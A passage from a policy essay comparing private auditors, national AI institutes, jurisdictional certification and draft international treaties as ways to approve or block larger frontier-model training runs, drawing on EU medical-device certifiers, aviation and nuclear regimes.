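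From 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who know frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must hand over all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. But the law mostly requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so the auditor largely checks whether the developer follows its own rules.

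None of the three laws lets an evaluator block a training run. Under SB 813, no developer has to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing a model. In Illinois the audit ends in a report, and a redacted copy goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A developer could receive a damning report and start a larger run a month later. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaking the Illinois law. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small compared with the revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

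Another part of the Illinois law looks a little like a gate. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses and its main owners, and the developer pays a fee. Nobody judges whether the model is safe, but the legislature has already made a filing a condition of development, and it could turn that filing into a gate by requiring an evaluator's certificate with it.

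California considered something closer to private certification but drew back. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), early versions of the bill would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. The first version made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The enacted law includes neither protection, and an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case.

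Under the early drafts, a mistaken certificate would have shifted much of the cost of an accident from the developer to its victims, while the certifier risked only its designation. The enacted California laws leave the developer liable, which seems better, but they too lack a provision for damages against an evaluator that wrongly clears a model. An evaluator whose approval is required for a larger training run should probably have to carry insurance against its own mistakes, which would give the insurer a reason to check its work. Insurers are already interested in AI audits, as Kahn reports, and one specialist firm is among AVERI's donors.

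DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the verification organisations that large developers would have to hire. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

### How Europe checks its private certifiers

The European Union has used private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s, and the system's failures are instructive. A manufacturer of a heart valve or an insulin pump must obtain a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation, before selling the device. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, a national authority designates and supervises it, and its certificate is valid throughout the EU. A notified body can keep a device off the market by refusing to certify it, a power that no auditor in California or Illinois has.

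In the system's worst failure, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits to the company between 1998 and 2008 but never had the implants tested. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010. When an injured patient sued, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. National law determined whether patients could recover money from the notified body.

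In terms of assurance levels, TÜV Rheinland relied on the company's word, and the company lied. In response, the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires surprise audits at least once every five years. It also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. Manufacturers may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier.

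The EU also changed how it checks the certifiers. Before 2013, a national authority could designate a notified body largely on its own judgment, so a lax authority could let a weak certifier into the whole European market. Since then, a joint team has taken part in the assessment. Under the 2017 rules, the team normally has one expert from the European Commission and two from member states other than the applicant's. They examine the applicant's documents and visit its premises alongside the national authority. The national authority can later suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can do so if the authority fails to deal with a notified body that no longer meets the requirements.

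Joint assessment would suit a compute gate because it gives State B a part in the process without giving it the developer's secrets. Experts from B could join the team that examines A's evaluators. They would study how an evaluator chooses its tests, read its past reports and interview its staff, without needing to see the weights of A's 10^25 model. If they found the evaluator incompetent, they could object before it certified anything.

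Strict accreditation causes delays. Europe's stricter rules for medical devices left it with too few designated bodies to recertify all the devices already on sale, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years to avoid shortages. The postponement kept existing devices on the market, but a shortage of evaluators at a compute gate would hold up training runs, and developers would press for faster accreditation. Europe also has the Commission as final arbiter, and all the member states have agreed to accept its decisions. If state B's experts objected to one of state A's evaluators and A disagreed, no higher authority could withdraw the licence.

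## The case for national institutes, with an international check on each state

A private evaluator can hold up a training run only if a law gives its certificate force, as EU law does for notified bodies. Even a private refusal therefore depends on public authority, and supporters of national institutes would have the state do the judging as well. To address the dispute between State A and State B over A's evaluators, they would have an international body inspect how each state regulates its developers. A state that failed the inspection would lose trade.

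### Powers that only a state has

Private evaluators see only what their contracts allow, so a developer could probably leave a worrying result out of its safety case without their finding out. A government institute with the right legal powers could question staff under oath, prosecute anyone who lied and order the developer to produce its test logs. Even if the institute seldom used these powers, the developer would know that hiding a result might lead to prosecution.

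States also know things that they cannot share. When a model gives a partly correct answer about a pathogen or a nuclear device, the tester needs to know whether the correct part is what an amateur would lack. The best judges are people who have worked on such weapons or on defences against them, and they are bound by secrecy laws. In the United States, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff test models before release. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them.

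Finally, a state can stop a run. It can forbid the run and back the order with fines or seizure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, notes that regulators already have to approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance. Belfield also describes a second method, in which the government lets only developers that submit to oversight accumulate the large concentrations of advanced chips that a frontier run needs. A developer refused permission for a 10^26 FLOP run would then lack the chips for it. This method is less effective against a company that already owns the chips, though they go out of date quickly and the company would need new ones to stay competitive.

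### What the main bodies may do today

Existing institutes mostly lack these powers. The bodies that have some of them use them on finished models.

| Body | May it test? | May it demand access? | May it block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| US centre at the Commerce Department (CAISSI) | If the developer agrees | No | No, though the department itself has blocked models under export law |
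| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the EU market, through the European Commission |
| Chinese agencies | Yes, before public release | Yes | Yes, for services offered to the public in China |

The British institute relies on influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it has no direct regulatory powers, but its work feeds into other regulators' decisions, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

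The Biden administration created the US centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists its 2025 mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating national security risks with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.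 Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more weight.

The US government did block two frontier models in 2026, through export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on two export-control powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled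 technology, and it had said in published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the order exceeds the government's authority.

No private evaluator could have done this, and the episode is the best recent evidence that states can act fast, but it is poor evidence that they act on their own institutes' tests. The US centre seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The department never published the letter, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that people close to the case dispute what prompted it. He also warns that case-by-case orders can add up to a rule without anyone outside government having a chance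 to comment. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that two weeks after the order the commerce secretary let selected partners use Mythos 5, having decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place". A developer cannot prepare for a test when only a minister's judgment determines what counts as passing. The order also left Anthropic free to train a larger model.

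The American arrangements may change again. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from October to recommend a federal response to AI risks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

The EU has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the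 Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, but they do not have to wait for a reply. A company training in Texas could still finish the run even if it lost its European customers.

China spreads oversight across several agencies, with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, in the lead. Seven of them jointly issued the 2023 rules on generative AI services. A company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could sway public opinion. Officials can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, or order it to suspend the service. The assessments deal heavily with content, including political content, and the rules do not cover a model that the developer keeps to itself. China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of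 research bodies without regulatory powers.

So none of the four candidates for national certifier has the power to refuse a training run before it starts, and a legislature would have to create it.

### Delegating tests and keeping the signature

An institute that decides on training runs need not run every test itself. In February 2025 the US institute authorised the data-labelling company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the institute and Scale AI would jointly write the criteria, in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and that a developer could take the tests once and share the results with institutes around the world. The arrangement spared the government some of the cost of building test facilities.

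The institute had no power to sign off, though, so this is not an example of a state delegating tests while keeping sign-off. The testing was voluntary, and each company chose whether to show the institute its results, so a developer that did badly could withhold them.

At a compute gate, the institute would have to close that gap. It would approve the tests and set the pass mark before A's developer applied. The outside evaluator would run the tests on the 10^25 model and send the full results straight to the institute, so the developer could not withhold them. Institute staff would rerun a sample, add any classified tests, judge what the results imply for the 10^26 run, and decide whether to approve it. The AI Act already contains the legal part of this arrangement, since the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf but decides what to do about the findings.

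Delegation of this kind keeps most of the advantages of private evaluators, including their staff and their competing methods. It fails if the institute can no longer question the results, because its signature then becomes a formality. Rerunning a sample of the evaluations is therefore worthwhile even when the evaluator is good.

### Certifying states

A national institute's approval carries weight at home. To give it weight abroad, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, a four-step scheme in which an international body certifies a state's regulatory system and the state regulates its own developers.

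1. An International AI Organization agrees minimum safety standards with national regulators.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The organisation examines whether the law matches the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce it. If both hold, it certifies the state.
4. The certified state licenses its developers and punishes those that break the rules.

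Trager and colleagues describe three example licences: one for models above a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, one for the companies that train them, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would have to tell its regulator about the training procedure, data and hardware before building the model, and data centres could not sell computing power to an unlicensed project. For a compute gate, the international standard would also have to specify the cap, the size of each step and the evidence required to take it.

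A state that fails certification would face trade penalties. Certified states would refuse to import goods with AI from an uncertified state anywhere in their supply chain, and could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to that state. The organisation might make these bans a condition of certification. Punishing a cheat normally hurts the punisher too, so each state hopes that others will do it. Under this condition, a state that kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk its own certificate, and states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that this could also make the regime brittle, because the exit of one large market might lead others to leave.

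They borrowed the design from three existing regimes.

| Field | Who examines the state | What a failing state risks |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Other states may ban its airlines |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Foreign ports may detain its ships or turn them away |
| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force | A place on a public grey or black list |

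In aviation, ICAO audits each state's safety oversight and publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's regulator falls short. States can also get help improving their oversight. After a 2016 ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. For states too small to run an AI regulator, Trager and colleagues would go further and let the international organisation monitor developers directly at the state's request.

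The record of these regimes is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, though aircraft also improved a great deal over that period. They also report that the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. The figures do support the claim that governments, including rival ones, will submit to inspection of their regulators when market access depends on it.

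The trade penalty would protect other states less well in AI than in aviation. An unsafe airline endangers people in State B mostly by flying there, so banning its flights removes most of the danger. An unsafe 10^26 model in an uncertified state could still harm B if somebody stole the weights, used the model to attack B's networks or lost control of it. Refusing to buy goods made with the model would punish the state that allowed it but do little to prevent these harms.

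### Belfield's chip condition

Belfield would apply the penalty earlier, by making chip imports depend on the certificate. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the international agency had not found compliant. It is modeled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states outside International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. A state that later complied could resume buying chips.

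A ban on chips affects the training run itself, while a ban on goods comes after it. The chip ban also needs few participants, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the key parts of the supply chain. Belfield's agency would monitor projects as well as governments, and might eventually send its own inspectors into data centres. Belfield thinks it differs only in degree from the scheme of Trager and colleagues.

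Belfield acknowledges that chip controls encourage smuggling, research into training methods that need less computing power, and home-grown chip industries. Countries that import many chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent rules made by the countries that produce them. Belfield also thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the current controls do not.

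The chip condition would also affect states unequally. It would put heavy pressure on a state that imports its chips. But if State A were the United States, the other four suppliers would have to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment from their most powerful ally because its AI regulator had been lax, which is hard to imagine. An international check matters most for the states with the largest training runs, and one of them, the United States, is nearly immune to this penalty.

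### State B's challenge

In the earlier example of an application for a 10^26 run, State A has a certificate, its institute has tested the 10^25 model, and its government has approved the run. State B thinks the approval is wrong. Under jurisdictional certification, B can ask the international organisation to re-examine A's law, its institute's staff and powers, and its handling of past applications. B cannot ask for a second test of the model, read the safety case, or delay the run while the organisation considers the complaint.

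Reviewing a whole regulatory system would probably take months, and the run might take weeks. If the organisation found against A, the 10^26 model would already exist. A gate built on this scheme would need at least a rule for runs in progress when a state loses its certificate.

The organisation would also learn less from past decisions than it could in aviation. An aviation regulator oversees thousands of flights a day, and poor oversight eventually shows up in incident reports. Belfield expects only a few companies to attempt frontier runs, once or twice a year each. If A hosts three of them, its institute would decide three to six cases a year. As with a developer that certifies itself, an unbroken record of approvals would not show whether the institute had been careful.

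In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list issuing certificates and licences among the possible functions of an international institution, but they expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. Trager and colleagues also see this difficulty, because the great powers share an interest in safe air travel and in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, but their interests in AI partly diverge, and some governments might use inspections to learn what a rival's best companies can do.

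That fear is also the main argument for leaving assessment of the model to A's institute. An inspector who understood the 10^25 model well enough to judge its successor would learn things that could help B build one. National institutes keep each state's secrets behind what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". They suggest two ways to give B more assurance without breaching that firewall. B could keep its own programme for assessing foreign regulators, as the FAA does alongside ICAO. States could also pass sensitive evidence to the organisation under strict confidentiality, as they have done with the IAEA, which lets only a few staff see such intelligence and allows governments to brief its director general in private.

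The reply works well between states that already trust each other's regulators. Canada could accept that the British institute had done its job without seeing the weights of a British model. If A and B are rivals, B has to rely on an institute that answers to A's government. B's assessments of that institute could justify a trade ban but could not stop the training run.

A larger gap in the scheme is that Trager and colleagues limit it to civilian AI. They exclude systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder to negotiate. A compute gate could hardly allow this exemption. A 10^26 model could be as dangerous in a defence ministry as in a company, and a government whose institute was about to refuse a run could take over the project and call it military. B would then have no certificate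 to challenge. If A and B are rivals, B will want someone it trusts to examine the 10^25 model itself, whoever owns it, before the larger run begins.

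## The case for an international body that reviews and signs

Developers, private evaluators and national institutes in State A all answer to that state's authorities, yet an unsafe 10^26 FLOP model could harm State B just as badly. Supporters of an international body therefore argue that an organisation answerable to both states should review the file on each large run, including its safety case and test results, and approve the run before it starts.

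A would gain from this too, because B has its own developers. A government that would never unilaterally let foreign examiners into its leading company might do so in exchange for the same access to its rival's. The body would review more cases than any national institute, perhaps six to twelve a year if A and B each host three developers, and could compare how well developers in both countries predicted their next models. If the treaty covered government-run projects, it would also close the military loophole.

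### One draft treaty in two versions

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers argue that superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. It has two versions, which divide authority very differently. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The other is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at the institute published in November 2025.

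Both versions forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision from 10^22 FLOP up to that cap. They also forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, so a developer could not get around the cap by continuing to train an old one. If states raised the supervised range to include 10^26 FLOP, the same procedure would work as a compute gate.

The opening articles are nearly the same in both. In Article I, each state promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so such a developer could not plead that it had meant to make something harmless.

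The versions differ in Article III, which sets up the body. The web version creates an International Superintelligence Agency. All member states meet in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each. The conference elects ten members of a fifteen-seat Executive Council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats. A Technical Secretariat under a director-general does the daily work. The Council takes most decisions by simple majority, and nobody has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the compute cap.

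*Article IV* of the web version contains the nearest thing to a gate procedure. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP goes through these steps:

1. The state reports the run to the agency before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff get supervised access to the training data, and the agency can refuse the run if that access is inadequate.
2. The agency has 30 days to answer. If it says nothing, the run may start. It can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, and the state can appeal against excessive delay to the director or the Council.
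3. The agency approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. The state reports each change as it happens.
4. During the run, the agency can ask for checkpoints. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until it considers training safe again.
5. After the run, the agency can ask for the final model. Under Article XIII its own officials may test the model, at the agency's facilities or in a monitored data centre.

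Under a separate rule, a state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval.

Approval by silence is an odd default for a safety gate. It protects developers from a slow bureaucracy, but a busy or negligent agency would approve a run without reviewing it. The agency's right to extend the deadline prevents this only if someone remembers to use it. For a 10^26 run, it is safer to treat silence as refusal, with the same right of appeal.

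The list of required documents is also too short for a compute step. It covers code, compute and data, but the agency decides whether to ask for a safety case or test results on the previous model. Test results matter more under Article XIII, where they help the agency decide whether to change the limits. So in this treaty a compute step would mean raising the cap for everybody at once, after the director-general proposes it and the Council approves. Nobody would gain a lead by being certified first. Each run inside the new band would still need its own approval, which would give the agency a chance to stop a careless developer. A single project can also exceed the cap if two-thirds of the Council agree, but this exception is meant for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

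### Two signatures instead of fifteen votes

Scher and colleagues make the United States and China the only initial members of their Executive Council, which can act only by consensus. Either country can veto a decision by the Coalition Technical Body, the counterpart of the web version's Secretariat. Before a run in the supervised band begins, inspectors representing both countries must be present at the training site and approve the run in writing. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes, and silence does not count as approval. The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list.

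| | Web version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Fifteen states | United States and China, with room for more |
| Usual decision rule | Majority, no veto | Consensus, and each member can veto the technical body |
| Approval before a run | The agency; 30 days' silence counts as approval | Written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| What other states learn about a declared run | At most a summary of test results, as a rule | The United States and China receive everything |
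| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |

Scher and colleagues base their design on the view that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They want to centralise only the functions that states cannot perform separately. They say participants would not have to trust one another blindly, because each superpower would run its own verification, using its intelligence services as well as the technical body's data, which the body would not be allowed to filter.

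This answers B's worry better than the web version does, at least if B is China or the United States, because B's own inspector would be in A's data centre with the power to refuse. But it also changes the body's role, since the body would hold the file while two rival governments sign. Other states are worse off because they have no vote, though a dangerous model could harm them just as much. The Council may invite them to its discussions and show them sensitive information.

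Both versions deal with a complaint far faster than jurisdictional certification could. Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. A 10^26 run on a large cluster would take about twelve days, so B could have its answer before the run finished. The Council can then order extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

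Inspections are a weak point of the paper. Article X gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and allows up to twenty such inspections a year in each country. The paper requires the Council to approve each one unanimously, whereas the web version requires only a majority. Under the unanimity rule, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, and the other would have to rely on satellites, informants and the threat of leaving.

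Approval also means little if a developer can train elsewhere. Under Article V, states must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days. A cluster just under that limit would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Articles VI to IX add controls on chip production, chip use and research. In the web version, a state that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters under supervision, so it could not start a large run immediately after leaving.

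Even with all this machinery, Scher and colleagues do not think an international body could judge a truly dangerous run today. They reject licensing as an alternative to a halt because, they argue, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". They suggest lifting the restrictions only when researchers have a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse. They also suggest a globally monitored development project. Until the restrictions are lifted, the body's main job would be to refuse permission for larger runs. Making the certifier international would not make up for weak tests, though this problem applies equally to the other three kinds of certifier.

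### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would build the international layer from existing institutes. Their conditional treaty would cover civilian and military models above a compute threshold that the institutes set and revise. National institutes or other public bodies would test the models periodically during development, with access to their inner workings. The institutes could also require a safety case. Accredited private bodies could audit the developer's security and risk management, because such audits are common in other dangerous industries and seldom expose the most sensitive information.

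The paper is less clear about who decides. Its abstract gives an international network of institutes authority to pause development. In its detailed recommendations, the institutes judge whether the risk is unacceptable and the states "ensure its development is paused". These accounts are consistent if the network's judgment is binding and each state enforces it at home. Otherwise A's government could receive the network's objection and do nothing.

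The recommendations also leave a gap between two standards of proof. The institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but the duty to pause applies when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. An institute that was neither convinced nor able to prove danger would not know what to do, and this could well be the usual situation at a compute step. Scholefield and colleagues also don't explain whose view prevails if A's institute is satisfied and B's is not. Because of security clearances, an institute may be able to test in depth only models developed in its own country, so B's institute might have only A's results to go on.

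Several earlier proposals would let an international laboratory train models larger than anyone else would be allowed to train, above 10^23 FLOP in one treaty draft and 10^24 in another. Scholefield and colleagues give no exemption to such a laboratory. This seems right, since a body that both trained and certified the largest models would be certifying its own work, with no outsider left to object.

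They see a clearer role for international staff in inspecting data centres, where a neutral team would arouse less suspicion than a rival's.

### Joint testing without a joint decision

National institutes already test models together without a treaty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed the new name and a change of mandate in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom now coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

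The network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a November 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its ability in several languages. Small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model to run efficiently, affected the scores.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the February 2025 exercise, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the safeguards held up better in some than in others. Part of the disagreement in the results came from the marking, because human reviewers and AI graders did not always agree.

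The third round, from July 2025, appears to be the latest. It tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same Australian department, lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The institutes focused more on testing methods than on the models' scores because there is no settled way to test agents yet.

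These differences would matter at a gate. Suppose the 10^25 model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A's institute will probably see a failure if it gives the model one attempt. B's institute has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success if it gives the model ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Two honest, competent institutes could therefore send their governments opposite reports. An international body would have to fix the number of attempts, the prompts, the software and the scoring before anyone applied. The joint exercises are the best rehearsal for this so far.

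The network's testing rounds have limits as a model for the gate itself. Nothing depended on the results, so no institute had a reason to skew them. China is not a member of the network, and the United States, though a member, is not among the nine participants that UK AISI names for the third round. The network has therefore shown that friendly institutes can agree on procedures, which is the easier half of the problem.

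### Shared data, separate judgments

The nuclear test-ban organisation shows how states that distrust one another can share evidence without issuing a joint verdict. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless operates a worldwide system of sensors that detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive traces.

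Article II of the treaty, in the text that Justice Canada publishes, gives the organisation a conference of all member states, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat that includes an International Data Centre. The Council would have 51 members from six regions, according to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The Data Centre collects and processes the readings and passes them to the member states, leaving each state to judge whether a suspicious tremor was a bomb. Once the treaty is in force, 30 of the 51 Council members would have to vote for an on-site inspection.

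At a compute gate, the equivalent would be an international laboratory that ran agreed tests on the 10^25 model and sent identical results to A and B. Neither government would have to accept the other's interpretation of the results, or the laboratory staff's. American and Chinese officials are very unlikely to let an international civil servant tell them what is safe, so this arrangement may be the most they would accept at first.

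The arrangement is harder to copy for AI for two reasons. First, detailed results from a frontier model could help B build its own, whereas a seismic reading reveals little about how to build a bomb. Second, sensors report an explosion after it happens, but a gate requires a decision before the training run, so somebody must turn A's approval and B's doubts into a yes or a no. Scher and colleagues come close to combining monitoring with decision-making, since their technical body shares everything with both governments and lets each refuse.

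### Capture, leaks and staff

The states that control an international body may use it for their own purposes. In the November 2025 paper, the Council's members pay the regular budget and can appoint and recall the director-general. The usual reply, that rival states watch each other, has some force here. If a recall needs consensus, as the paper's general rule on Council decisions implies, the United States could not remove a director-general for refusing to approve an American training run unless China agreed.

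Rivalry between the United States and China offers no protection when both want larger training runs. Each might approve the other's run in return for approval of its own, and leave the rest of the world to share the risk. A fifteen-member Council makes this bargain harder. But the great powers could still trade aid or access to chips for the votes of elected members, most of whom would lack the expertise to question the technical advice. Even so, A would have to win over several governments, whereas a national institute has to resist only one.

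The spread of dangerous knowledge is a harder objection, because the two versions of the draft treaty handle it in opposite ways. In the web version, the agency keeps information about a declared run to itself unless the run violates the treaty. Its own officials conduct the tests, and a state can access a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. That limits leaks to rivals, but B must trust the agency's staff, some of whom may be A's citizens. In the paper, both superpowers see everything, so B doesn't have to trust the agency as much but also learns more. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

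The list of approved techniques would reduce the damage a little, since the training code should contain only methods the technical body has already examined. However, the list would also become a guide to what works, and developers would have to reveal their best ideas to get them onto it. Inspectors are not allowed to take storage devices or data out of a training site, but they will remember what they read. Methods for testing a model under seal could ease this conflict between inspection and secrecy, if they prove reliable.

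An international body would face the same shortage of experts as private evaluators. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They also cite David Luan, who ran Amazon's laboratory for general AI and estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. An agency on a UN-style budget would compete for the same people with some of the richest companies in the world.

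A halt would help at first because it would leave many of these researchers with less to do. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Scholefield and colleagues report a related argument, that a joint research programme would attract talent to the institutions that oversee an agreement. National institutes could also lend staff, though those examiners would take what they had learned home with them. These remedies work best while training is paused. Once it could resume, companies would want their researchers back, and the agency could lose its examiners just as applications began to arrive.

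## Who is competent to run the tests and read the results

All four kinds of certifier would have to hire from the same small pool of experts, so it matters which parts of the work each can do well. Testing a model for a compute gate takes four skills: designing a test that measures the right danger, running it without causing harm, drawing out everything the model can do, and interpreting the result.

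### Matching the tester to the test

Who should design a test depends largely on whether it involves secrets. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four arrangements: a national institute writes the test alone, an institute writes it with hired experts, an outside group writes it with a grant, or the developer writes it. The paper first identifies which organisations have the expertise, money, classified information and model access that a particular test requires. It then compares them on speed, independence, and whether a public body would notice if the test did not work, to select one.

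This method assigns two similar biology tests to different groups. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign the design to national institutes and other public bodies. Testing whether a model helps people by explaining unclassified biology requires expert biologists but probably no classified information, so they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can verify. They would also fund outside groups to test cyberattack ability, because much of the expertise is outside government.

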